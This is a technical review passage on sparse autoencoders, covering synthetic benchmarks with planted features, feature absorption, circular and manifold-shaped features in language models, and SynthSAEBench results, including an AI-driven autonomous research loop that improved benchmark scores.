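| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 128 to 512 | 4 to 8 | No aligned dictionary |

When there are as many latents as features and plenty of dimensions, good reconstruction largely determines the directions. With 256 latents in 64 dimensions, a huge number of dictionaries reconstruct well, so the choice among them depends almost entirely on the sparsity term. Here the sparsity term wasn't enough. In one setting, about 123 of the 256 latents were on at once, when only eight features were. In the worst settings, the directions were also little better than chance. Their median best cosine was 0.47, and the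 formula given earlier puts the best match for 256 random directions in 64 dimensions at about 0.42.

The penalties in Plascencia's runs may have been too weak. They ranged from 0.0002 to 0.02 in the notation used for Sharkey and colleagues' SAEs, which recovered features with strengths below 1 at penalties of 0.015 to 0.15. But recovery in Plascencia's runs got worse from the second-strongest penalty to the strongest, so a stronger one might not help.

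These results don't contradict absorption, because a parent's latent can't develop gaps if no latent points along the parent. The earlier experiments describe what happens once an SAE has nearly found the features, and these results show that an SAE may not get that far. The results are weaker evidence about the effect of nesting itself, because nesting a pair also makes its child 32 times rarer, so each nested child appeared in only about 256 of the 262,144 training samples. Plascencia didn't test Matryoshka, matching-pursuit or tree-structured SAEs on these data.

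### Does the planted tree decide the winner?

The data alone don't determine which code is correct in the worked example. Suppose a second experimenter plants two features with no hierarchy. One points along p and fires with strength 1 on 15% of samples. The other points midway between p and c and fires with strength 1.41 on a different 5%. The resulting samples are identical to those in the first experiment. An SAE that returns p and c therefore recovers the planted features in the first experiment but not the second, while an SAE that returns the absorbing code recovers them only in the second. A Matryoshka SAE's bias toward p and c comes from its loss, not the samples.

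The same ambiguity affects Chanin and colleagues' main toy experiment, because its features have fixed strengths. For the same reason, it affects Bussmann and colleagues' tree wherever a parent's children never fire together. The ambiguity disappears if the parent's and child's strengths vary independently, since samples with both features then fill the whole region between p and c. One latent is no longer enough to represent these samples, and the planted pair is the natural solution. Partial absorption when the parent's strength varies is therefore better evidence that SAEs fail than the cleaner result with fixed strengths.

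Each remedy also did well on synthetic data that suited it. Bussmann and colleagues generated data from a tree of general and specific features, and the Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree. Costa and colleagues added overlap between siblings but kept parents orthogonal to children, as matching pursuit assumes, and the Matryoshka SAE did worse than matching pursuit. They say matching pursuit may be a poor fit for features without a hierarchy. When Cao and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 small, it reconstructed activations best but had clearly more absorption than a plain TopK SAE, so its success on the synthetic tree didn't carry over.

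The Matryoshka SAE has better support, because its absorption rate on Gemma was a tenth of BatchTopK's. But the first-letter task is a hierarchy, with a common parent and rare children, so it doesn't test how much the nested loss hurts when features have no hierarchy. The loss may do some harm there, because on Korznikov and colleagues' independent features with unequal firing rates, the Matryoshka SAE missed some of the most frequent ones, which its first group of latents should find most easily.

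## What happens when real features are not single directions?

Nearly all the generators described so far add up fixed directions, each multiplied by one number. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, for example, the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. Tests on such data can show whether a method finds the directions, but they can't show whether features in a real network are single directions. If a feature takes two or more numbers to describe, no single decoder column can represent it fully, and the usual scores don't work because there is no single true direction to compare a column with.

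### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims and dispute only the first, that every feature lies along a line. The second is that an activation is a sparse sum of features.

To do so, they need a way to tell a real two-dimensional feature from two ordinary features that happen to share a plot. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

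- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude could be an example.
- The cases fall into two groups that never overlap, one of which needs fewer dimensions. Breed of dog would be an example if each breed had its own axis.

A two-dimensional feature is irreducible if its coordinates are dependent under every rotation and shift, and no sizeable share of its points lies on one line. Points spread around a circle meet both conditions. Their coordinates are dependent because a point at the far right must have a height of zero, and no line contains a sizeable share of them because a line meets a circle at most twice.

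Real data never fit such definitions exactly, so the researchers use two measures. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Circular features appeared in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open language models, when SAE latents were grouped by the similarity of their decoder directions and activations were rebuilt from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The days group in GPT-2 had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475, which means that nearly half of its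 points fitted in a narrow band, a smaller share than in a typical group. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the two measures combined.

A model might have a circle in its activations and never use it. To check, the researchers gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and both did much better on months. GPT-2 has the circle but can't do the task, and answered only 8 correctly.

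In the two better models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to a circle. They moved the point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried positions all over the plane, and the answer depended on the angle. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" landed between the neighbouring days, as they should if the circle represents time.

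This is strong evidence that the models use the plane for these tasks. It is weaker evidence against describing features as directions, because any point in a plane is a combination of two directions. Engels and his coauthors accept that their features are linear in this looser sense. Shi and colleagues note that correlated one-dimensional features can also produce a circle, so the interpretation is still contested.

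### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose a feature is a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE covers the circle with n evenly spaced latents and activates only the nearest one. If the point is at an angle θ from that latent's decoder column, the best activation is cos θ, and the squared error is sin²θ. The error is largest for points halfway between two columns, where it is sin²(π/n).

| Latents | Worst squared error | Explained variance | Lowest cosine between any point and its nearest column |
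|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 82% | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 94% | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.97 |
| 24 | 0.02 | 99% | 0.99 |

When a feature such as the day of the week is not a single direction, each added latent improves reconstruction, but no single latent represents the whole feature. Seven latents might each represent one day, while most of a set of twelve would fall between days.

MMCS requires a list of planted directions, and here there are several reasonable lists. If the experimenter lists the two axes of the plane, four latents pointing both ways along those axes score 1.0. The same four latents turned by 45° reconstruct the circle just as well but score only 0.71. Twelve latents score at least 0.97 whichever axes the experimenter chooses, or if the list contains the seven days instead. MMCS therefore depends on how many latents there are and how they are rotated, and it doesn't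 show whether the SAE has treated the circle as one feature.

### More tiles or more features?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle, which is an example of a manifold (a smooth curve or surface). The loss kept falling slowly as they added latents, and it could take dozens of latents to level off.

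The penalty explains this. An SAE can rebuild any point exactly from the two columns on either side of it, and the average total size of the two latents is then

tan(π/n) ÷ (π/n)

For a feature spread evenly around a unit circle, the mean L1 norm of the latent activations is 1.27 with 4 evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. Each extra latent lowers the L1 penalty a little, even though 4 latents already reconstruct the feature perfectly.

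The researchers worry that an SAE will use latents on common manifolds that it could have used for rare features. By the formula, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a 25th latent lowers the circle's loss by about 0.000045 each time the circle is active. A first latent for an ordinary feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by about 0.9 each time that feature fires. The 25th latent is the better choice only if the circle is active about 20,000 times as often as the ordinary feature. Korznikov and colleagues' test had firing rates that far apart.

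Michaud and colleagues generalize the argument by treating training as a problem of allocating latents. They assume that the i-th most common feature fires at a rate proportional to 1 ÷ i^(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to 1 ÷ n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation where α was 0.5 and only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

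They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and some of their evidence suggests otherwise. When they let the strength of the feature vary, with points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had apparently learned one column for the positive direction and one for the negative direction of each axis. Engels and colleagues found that their circles also varied in radius, so varying strength may be the realistic case.

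A likely reason is that a ReLU latent fires on everything beyond a flat boundary. A boundary that covers 30° either side of the column at radius 1 covers 64° either side at radius 2 and misses points at radius 0.5 altogether, so a latent can't cover the same slice of the circle at every strength. The same reasoning applies to JumpReLU SAEs, which also stopped improving early. It may not apply to TopK SAEs, which the researchers didn't test here, because keeping only the largest activations can divide the plane into wedges.

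Michaud and colleagues also checked whether latent directions crowd together in Gemma Scope's SAEs, and found that few latents had a very close neighbour. In one SAE, some pairs had a cosine above 0.97, but one latent in each of those pairs was dead. This is evidence against thousands of latents crowding onto one small manifold, but not against a moderate number tiling it. Seven latents evenly spaced around a circle are 51° apart, with a cosine of only 0.62, so they would not appear as close neighbours.

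Their estimate of α seems to be mistaken. They measured how fast firing rates fall with rank in Gemma Scope, got exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and took these to be α. But the exponent in their own formula is 1 + α, so α would be negative. That is outside the range their theory assumes, but on the harmless side. The steeper exponents of 1.00 to 1.20 mentioned earlier would put α between 0 and 0.2. The worst manifolds they tried, hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, had a β of about 0.05, so the harmful case remains possible for such shapes.

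### Every SAE design suits some shapes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the encoder's activation rule fixes the shape of the region where a latent can fire, so a latent can match a concept exactly only if the concept occupies a region of that shape. The flat boundary of a ReLU latent is one example.

| SAE | Where a latent fires | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
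| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat cut separates from the rest |
| TopK | A set of wedges from the origin | Those that differ in angle and need equally many latents |
| SpaDE | Near a chosen point | Those that are far apart in distance |

SpaDE, the researchers' own design, measures the distance from the activation to each point in a learned list and turns these distances into non-negative weights that add up to 1, most of them zero.

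The concepts in these tests were planted as clusters of points. In the first test, the clusters lay in a plane, some far from the origin and others close to it, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of 1.0 for a cluster that a line could separate, but never above 0.5 for one that no line could separate. TopK had moderate F1 scores on both, and SpaDE scored 1.0 on both.

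The second test had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, varying along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents, k, for every cluster. It explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension, so no small k could reach 80% on all five. The other designs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

These data contain one concept at a time, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, while an activation in a language model presumably combines many. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a dictionary of points fails when concepts are added together. Suppose a sentence mentions a day and a month, and the activation is the sum of a point on each circle. Each learned point then has to represent one combination, such as a Tuesday in March, so covering them all takes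 7 × 12 = 84 points, none of which lies near either circle. A dictionary that treated the circles separately would need only 7 + 12 = 19. On Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE, which did best on separate clusters, explained about 62% of the variance, compared with roughly 85% for most of the ordinary SAEs.

### Planting manifolds

Bhalla and her coauthors also built a benchmark of 48 manifolds in superposition, six of each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They gave each manifold a random subspace of 128 dimensions and rescaled them all to the same average size. Each sample was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and k between 3 and 25 on two million samples.

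MMCS has no target here, so they used a score called restricted R²:

1. Take the samples that contain a given manifold, and record its true contribution to each.
2. Pick the few decoder columns that best account for those contributions.
3. Keep only those latents' activations and decode them.
4. Compute the share of the contribution's variance that they reproduce.

An SAE captures a circle in this sense if two latents reproduce it. This is slightly too strict for an ordinary SAE. Its latents can't be negative, so it needs at least three to reach every point around the centre of a plane. To account for this, a second version of the score allows up to two extra latents. Two other measures are how many latents respond to each manifold and how much of the manifold each latent covers.

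When k was very small, the SAEs used the same latents for unrelated manifolds. At intermediate values, a small group of latents covered each manifold's subspace. At large values, many overlapping latents responded to each manifold, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Restricted R² was highest at a k of about 4, but the groups were easiest to tell apart at 8 to 16. The second range fits the idea of capture better, because the four manifolds in a sample together span about ten dimensions, which four latents can't cover.

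In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found curved arrangements for colours, days and years, among others. They trained five SAE designs and applied the same score, using the model's activations on templated sentences as the true contributions. The score levelled off only at many more latents than a manifold has dimensions, as dilution predicts. Some latents for years fired on a particular final digit, while others followed the decade.

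Bhalla and colleagues then tried to group the latents that represent the same concept. They fitted a model that gives each pair of latents a coupling, which is positive if the two fire together more than their couplings to other latents explain and negative if they do so less. These couplings separated the latents for colours, days and temperature, but the cosines between decoder columns, which Engels and colleagues had used to find their circular features, did not. The comparison covers only three latents for each of the three concepts, so it is suggestive at best.

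Another approach is to change the SAE. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) arranges the latents in blocks and keeps or discards each block according to its overall magnitude. Within an active block, the latents can take any values, including negative ones, so a block can represent any point in its subspace. The paper tests this on a planted mixture of lines and curved manifolds, matches each one with the block whose firing best predicts its presence, and reports the R² of that block alone. Three versions of the method scored 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.99 for an oracle and about 0.53 for a TopK SAE.

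The generator built its data from low-dimensional subspaces, so those scores show how well block methods work when their assumption is true. More informative evidence comes from DINOv3, a real vision model, where the block methods described activations in fewer bits than ordinary SAEs did and found concepts that typically had two to four dimensions.

### Sums of regions

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose a different shape, based on DINOv2, an earlier version of the same vision model. Under their Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, a concept is a landmark called an archetype. Archetypes are grouped into sets, such as animals, colours or textures. For each active set, the network takes a weighted average of the archetypes, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the activation is the sum of these averages. An image patch might be mostly "rabbit" among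 the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum, the set of all points obtained by adding a point of one region to a point of another.

Under this hypothesis, features have a maximum, unlike directions, because a weighted average can't go beyond its landmarks. Steering a network by adding more and more "rabbit" will therefore eventually push the activation out of the region the network normally uses.

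The theoretical argument starts from attention, which lets a network combine information from different positions. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs, so the result has the proposed form. But those vectors change with the image, so the argument doesn't show that all images share a fixed list of landmarks, which a dictionary would need.

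The researchers present three observations, which they call preliminary. First, straight lines between patches' activations quickly leave the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stay close to it. Second, about ten archetypes per image reconstruct the patches as well as an SAE does. This comparison favours the archetypes, because they can be chosen afresh for each image, while the SAE has to use one dictionary for all images. Third, the archetypes fall into groups that are active together.

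Fel and colleagues prove that activations generally don't determine the regions that produced them, and this would be a problem for such planted data too. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles pointing opposite ways, and also the sum of three line segments. Two planted concepts with three archetypes each could therefore fill the same hexagon as three concepts with two archetypes each. The proof concerns only the region's shape, so the density of points within it might still distinguish the two cases. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at attention weights and earlier layers for the missing information.

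### How much do single directions miss?

Directions are a reasonable approximation because most of the manifolds found so far lie in subspaces spanned by a few directions. Bhalla and colleagues report that a few principal components, which are linear directions, describe their manifolds well. They list five of the nine concepts in their study as one-dimensional, including temperature, age and formality.

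Ordinary SAEs also preserve much of the structure they split up. Engels and colleagues found their circles with SAEs that assume single directions. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the SAE's plane worked nearly as well for changing the model's answer as a plane fitted directly to the task. At layer 6, the SAE's plane still worked, but the fitted plane had no effect. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that their columns agreed poorly but their activations along a given manifold agreed well.

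The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained missed most features even when every feature was a single direction, so poor recovery can happen without curved features.

The approximation is a bigger problem when someone wants to use a single latent. If seven latents cover the days of the week, increasing the Wednesday latent on a Tuesday activation pushes the activation off the circle instead of moving it along the circle to Wednesday. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single latents often works badly. A description of one latent can also mislead, because a latent that fires on years ending in 7 is hard to interpret without the others that track the decade.

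Nobody knows how many features are multi-dimensional, so it is unclear how often this matters. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret. They couldn't tell whether language models have few such features, whether most need more than two dimensions, or whether their method of grouping similar columns had missed them. Bhalla and colleagues' small comparison suggests that cosines between columns are a poor guide for grouping them. If so, the search could have missed many.

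## Can one synthetic benchmark combine these difficulties?

Most of the tests above study one difficulty at a time, often with only a handful of features. This makes causes easier to find, but it doesn't show how the difficulties interact, and scores aren't comparable across papers because each paper generates its own data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench in February 2026 to address both problems. It generates data with unequal firing rates, correlation, hierarchy and superposition, and includes one fixed set of planted features, SynthSAEBench-16k, for comparing SAE designs. Every feature is still a single direction, so the benchmark doesn't cover circles and other curved features.

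### One sample, step by step

The generator makes each activation as follows:

1. It draws a normally distributed random number for every feature. The numbers for different features are correlated.
2. It switches on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. A feature that should fire on 10% of samples has a threshold of 1.28, because a normal random number exceeds 1.28 10% of the time.
3. It draws a strength for each active feature from another normal distribution and replaces negative strengths with zero.
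4. It works down the trees from the roots and switches off any feature whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are on, it keeps one of them at random.
5. It multiplies each remaining child's strength by its parent's strength divided by the parent's average strength.
6. It adds up the active directions, each multiplied by its strength, and a constant vector.

The correlated numbers directly decide which features fire, so features do fire together, which was doubtful in Sharkey and colleagues' generator. The correlations are weak, though. The generator builds them from 25 hidden factors because a table for every pair of 16,384 features would have 268 million entries. Each feature has 25 random weights with a typical size of 0.1. The correlation between two features' numbers is the sum of the products of their weights, typically about 0.05 in either direction. At a correlation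 of +0.05, if two features each fire on 10% of samples, one fires on 11.6% of the samples that contain the other. If each fires on 0.1% of samples, that share is 0.17%.

Step 4 would make children rarer than intended, so the generator first raises their chances of firing. Suppose a parent fires on 10% of samples and each of its four children should fire on 2%. Dividing 2% by 10% gives each child a 20% chance of firing when the parent does. The generator multiplies this by 1.6 because, at 20% each, an average of 0.6 of a child's three siblings would fire with it. With the resulting 32% chance, and after the random choice among siblings, each child fires on 1.97% of samples.

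### The standard settings

| Setting | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 768 | The size of Pythia-160M |
| Length of an activation | 28 on average, standard deviation 5 | Roughly the same as at layer 10 of Pythia-160M |
| Planted features | 16,384 | Speed and a calculation about overlap |
| Firing rates | From 0.4 down to 0.0005, Zipf exponent 0.5 | Power laws in natural data, but the exponent is a choice |
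| Average strength | From 5 for the most frequent feature to 4 for the rarest | A choice |
| Correlation | 25 factors, weights of about 0.1 | A choice |
| Trees | 128 roots, four children per parent, three levels below the root | A choice |

With these settings, 34 features are active per sample on average. This number follows from the firing rates and the trees and isn't set directly.

Matching the length of the activations to Pythia's fixes only a combination of feature strength and L0. Four times as many active features at half the strength would give activations of about the same length. This matters because the proxy described earlier put the right L0 for Gemma 2 2B at around 200.

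The researchers chose 16,384 features partly because the generator can then produce 100 million samples in about five minutes, compared with four hours for a million features. They also argue that more features would hardly change the superposition. The average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15, and the chance formula gives 0.16 for 16,384 random directions and only 0.19 for a million. But that calculation covers only the directions, and a million features could also include much rarer ones than SynthSAEBench-16k has. Its rarest features should fire about once in 2,000 samples, so each appears around 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples. The firing rates span a factor of 800, compared with 20,000 in Korznikov and colleagues' test. Their distribution is also flatter than the one researchers have measured among the latents of real SAEs, with an exponent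 of 0.5 compared with 1.00 to 1.20.

Hierarchy is a much bigger part of the benchmark, with 10,880 of the 16,384 features in trees. According to Chanin's later description, the roots come first in the frequency order, followed by the lower levels of the trees and then by the 5,504 features that belong to no tree. The 4,096 most frequent features are therefore all in trees. By the Zipf formula, about eight roots are active in a typical sample, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's documentation for the benchmark gives about 25 active features among the most frequent 4,096. So about two descendants are active with each active root, and a root rarely fires alone, which is close to the worst case for absorption.

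### Reconstruction and recovery disagree

The researchers trained five designs with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five random seeds for each. For the designs that control sparsity through a penalty, an automatic controller adjusted the penalty during training until the SAE reached the target L0. The documentation gives these averages:

| SAE | Explained variance, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 25 | F1, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 20 | F1, L0 = 20 |
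|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.446 | 0.675 | 0.444 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.824 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.818 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.879 | 0.746 | 0.860 |
| Standard L1 | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.578 |

Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed best, but their latents were the worst at detecting planted features. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than three of the other designs but had the highest MCC and F1 at an L0 of 25. Worse reconstruction did not always come with better feature recovery, though, since the L1 SAEs reconstructed worst and also had the lowest MCC.

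The standard deviation across seeds was below 0.005 for every score in the table, so the gaps between most designs are much larger than the noise. But only the training varied between seeds, and all the SAEs were trained on the same planted features, so the small deviations don't show whether the ranking would hold with other features or settings.

Matryoshka's lead also depends on L0. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK had a slightly higher MCC, and Matryoshka's lead over it in F1 shrank from 0.15 to 0.04. The researchers attribute Matryoshka's weaker results at low L0 to latents that almost stop firing. The usual remedy is an extra loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error. They had already replaced this loss with a version designed for Matryoshka SAEs, which improved the scores most at low L0.

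Chanin trained another 35 SAEs on the benchmark to check whether the proxy scores used on language models track true recovery. The runs also showed how MCC and F1 vary with L0. MCC rose gently with L0 or levelled off. F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45 for every design except Matryoshka, whose F1 peaked at an L0 of 25 to 30. A higher L0 lets latents detect more of their features' appearances, but it also makes them fire when the features are absent. Absorption makes this worse, because when a parent's latent stays off, another latent can fire wrongly in its place. The documentation attributes some designs' better results at an L0 of 20 to absorption, even though the 4,096 most frequent features have a true L0 of about 25. Choosing L0 by MCC would therefore give a higher value than choosing it by F1.

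### What supervised probes can read

No SAE in the original paper had an F1 above about 0.88. To find out how much information was available, the researchers trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using two million activations labeled with whether each feature was on. They chose the threshold for each probe that gave the best F1. The average F1 on held-out activations was 0.974.

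The probes were trained with the correct answers and the SAEs weren't, so the comparison isn't fair, but it is a useful check on the encoder. A probe compares one weighted sum of the activation with a threshold, and a JumpReLU latent fires by the same rule. An encoder of this form could therefore detect the planted features almost perfectly, and its form can't explain an F1 of 0.73. O'Neill and colleagues proved that such an encoder must make errors, but their proof concerns exact feature strengths, which F1 doesn't measure.

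### More overlap, better reconstruction

The researchers varied superposition by changing the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536, while keeping 16,384 features and an L0 of 25. As the space shrank, the features' average overlap with their nearest neighbours rose from about 0.10 to 0.25. Explained variance fell for every SAE design except matching pursuit, where it rose even though MCC and F1 fell. The researchers conclude that matching-pursuit SAEs exploit chance overlaps between directions to improve their reconstructions.

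Greedy selection can reconstruct activations quite well in a crowded space even when the dictionary has learned no features. If matching pursuit chooses 25 of 4,096 random columns in 256 dimensions, one after another, a rough calculation gives the best column at each step a cosine of about 0.23 with whatever remains of the activation. Each step then removes about 5% of the remaining squared length, and 25 steps remove about 70% of the total. In 1,536 dimensions the best cosine is about 0.09, each step removes less than 1%, and 25 steps remove about 20%. An ordinary encoder picks all its latents at once, so it can't choose each column to fit what the previous ones left over.

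Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this is why SAEs with simple encoders are hard to beat, since a more flexible encoder can overfit in more ways. But ConSDL, a flexible method that solves for each sample's strengths separately, recovered independent features almost perfectly in 768 dimensions. It also refits strengths and penalises similar columns, so the different result could come from the training, the data or both.

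### Changing the other settings

The researchers also varied other properties of the benchmark:

- **Correlation.** They varied the size of the factor weights from 0 to 0.25. As correlation grew, explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear pattern. Rising reconstruction is what hedging predicts. They suspect that superposition and hierarchy drown out the effect of correlation.
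- **Strength.** When strengths varied more from sample to sample, MCC rose and F1 fell for all designs. The researchers' explanation is that large strengths make a direction stand out, while small ones are hard to tell from interference.
- **Depth.** They replaced the trees with deeper ones, with 128 roots, two children per parent and six levels below the root. The general pattern stayed the same.

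Chanin also tested versions with all firing rates halved or multiplied by 1.5. With halved rates, MCC no longer rose steadily with L0, so even the shape of the MCC curve depends on the firing rates.

The result for strength has another possible explanation. In the standard benchmark, a feature's strength typically varies by only about 0.6 around an average of 4 to 5, and step 5 makes a child's strength follow its parent's. When both are on, their sum therefore stays close to a line, and one latent along that line can replace two. This is the ambiguity described earlier for features of fixed strength, where the absorbing code fits the samples as well as the planted one. More variation moves the samples off the line, so training favors the planted directions.

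None of these changes removes the trees. Removing them would be a valuable control, because Matryoshka SAEs suit hierarchies and the benchmark contains a lot of hierarchy. The first nested group in the researchers' Matryoshka SAE even has 128 latents, which matches the number of roots in both the original and the deeper trees. The Matryoshka SAE did poorly on Korznikov and colleagues' independent features, so its lead on SynthSAEBench may not be a general advantage.

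### A dictionary a quarter of the size

The researchers recommend 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, to mimic SAEs that are too small for their language model. They consider it unrealistic to give the SAE one latent per feature, because nobody knows how many features a language model has.

This choice makes it impossible to recover all the features. A dictionary of the 4,096 most frequent planted directions would still have an MCC of 1.0, but training doesn't reward that dictionary. In a comment under *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, one of the benchmark's creators describes an experiment that trained only the 4,096 columns of a decoder, using the true feature strengths as input. The MCC was about 0.87. Even with a perfect encoder, the columns take on parts of the missing features.

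For example, most parents on the third level of the trees have four children that are too rare to get a latent. If exactly one of the four is on whenever the parent is, with about the same strength, the column with the lowest error is the parent's direction plus a quarter of each child's. Its cosine with the parent is 1/√1.25 = 0.89.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in SAE designs and training, since the features really are directions. The gap between Matryoshka's F1 and the probes' F1 supports this. Matryoshka's best MCC in the table, 0.79, is weaker evidence than it looks, because 0.13 of its 0.21 shortfall from a perfect score comes from the width of the dictionary under this training objective.

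Explained variance is also hard to interpret with so few latents. About 9 of the 34 active features in a sample are outside the most frequent 4,096. A dictionary of exactly the 4,096 most frequent features, with perfect strengths, would explain roughly 77% of the variance, allowing for differences in strength and for the mean activation. Matching pursuit explained 84%, so it must have captured variance from other features or from chance overlaps. The other four designs explained between 77% and 80% even though their directions were far from perfect, so they were presumably also compensating for their errors with latents that blend features.

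The width may also explain why Korznikov and colleagues found a different ranking on the same benchmark, with Matryoshka last. Their scores are too high for an average over all 16,384 features unless the dictionaries were very wide. They say they used the same hyperparameters as in their first experiment, which had one latent per planted feature. If they also used one latent per feature here, their dictionaries were four times as wide as the recommended ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test a plain TopK SAE, so the two sets of results overlap only partly. A public collection of SAEs, "SynthSAEBench Full-Width SAE Sweep", which Vafaii and colleagues cite, should make it easier to separate the effects of width and design.

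### Later SAEs

Scores on the benchmark soon became much better. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, the author ran Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic AI model, in a loop where it proposed a change to the SAE, trained the new version and wrote a report. Each SAE takes about 20 minutes to train, so the model could try many ideas. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the author. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

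The final version is a Matryoshka SAE with five changes:

- Training starts with a high L0 and lowers it gradually to the target. This fits the earlier finding that an SAE that starts with too low an L0 gets stuck.
- The smaller nested groups no longer adjust their latents to suit the intermediate groups, only to suit themselves and the full dictionary.
- The SAE sorts its latents by firing rate before dividing them into groups, so a latent that learns a common feature moves to an early group.
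- The loss gives slightly more weight to samples that the SAE reconstructs badly.
- The encoder checks its first answer once. It reconstructs the activation, runs the remaining error through the encoder, adds 0.3 times the result to its first estimates, and selects the active latents again.

The last idea comes from a 2010 paper on fast approximations to sparse coding, which the model found without prompting. A single correction worked best. With more than three corrections, the SAE explained more variance but matched the planted features less well, as also happened with matching pursuit. On this benchmark, making the encoder slightly more flexible therefore seems to help, but making it much more flexible seems to hurt.

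A commenter had run AI agents on the same task and reported an F1 of 0.989, higher than the probes' 0.974. The method behind that score does not change training but adds a check afterwards. For each active latent, it measures how well the latent's column fits the part of the activation that the other active latents leave unexplained, and switches the latent off if the fit is too weak. The check removes about a third of the active latents. It can beat the probes because it takes the other active latents into account, while each probe reads its feature in isolation.

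These newer SAEs have an F1 of 0.97 but an MCC of 0.84. A typical latent fires almost exactly when its feature is present, so it would be a good detector. However, its column still points partly towards other features, so using the column to edit a network would change those features too. The author had expected the narrow dictionary to harm detection as well and was surprised that it didn't.

All these gains come from repeated attempts on one fixed set of planted features, and the scores on that same set decided which changes to keep. Another commenter warned that such searches often select for noise. The scores vary little between seeds, so noise alone probably doesn't explain a rise from 0.88 to 0.97, but the changes may work only for these particular trees, rates and strengths. The author suspected that the model had over-optimised for them and planned to test this by building a set of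 synthetic models with different properties.

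## Do results on planted features carry over to real networks?

Raising F1 on SynthSAEBench from 0.88 to 0.97 is useful only if the same changes improve SAEs on language models, where nobody can measure F1. People who expect this usually begin with an argument about difficulty.

### The lower-bound argument

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a minimum test. Every feature in it is a direction by construction, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model, where some features may not be directions.

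This argument applies only to designs that fail. Success shows only that a method works for the firing rates, strengths and overlaps that the generator used. For instance, matching pursuit recovered a planted tree of features in which parents were orthogonal to their children, but on GPT-2 small it had clearly more absorption than a plain TopK SAE.

A failure carries over only if the language model is at least as hard as the synthetic data in every way that matters to the method. These include linearity, how much the features overlap, how many are on at once, how rarely or faintly they fire, and how many latents the SAE has for each feature. Nobody knows these values for a language model.

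In SynthSAEBench, a feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, and the formula for random directions gives 0.13 for that case. In a model with 6,000 dimensions, the nearest-neighbour cosine would stay below 0.1 even with ten trillion random directions. By this measure of overlap, the benchmark is harder than a large language model, so its difficulty isn't a lower bound on the large model's.

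But interference also depends on how many features are active. By the √(K/d) formula used earlier, interference is 0.21 of a typical feature strength for the benchmark, which has 34 active features. If the estimate of about 200 active features in Gemma 2 2B is right, interference there is 0.29, so the benchmark is easier by this measure. Each comparison depends on a guess about Gemma.

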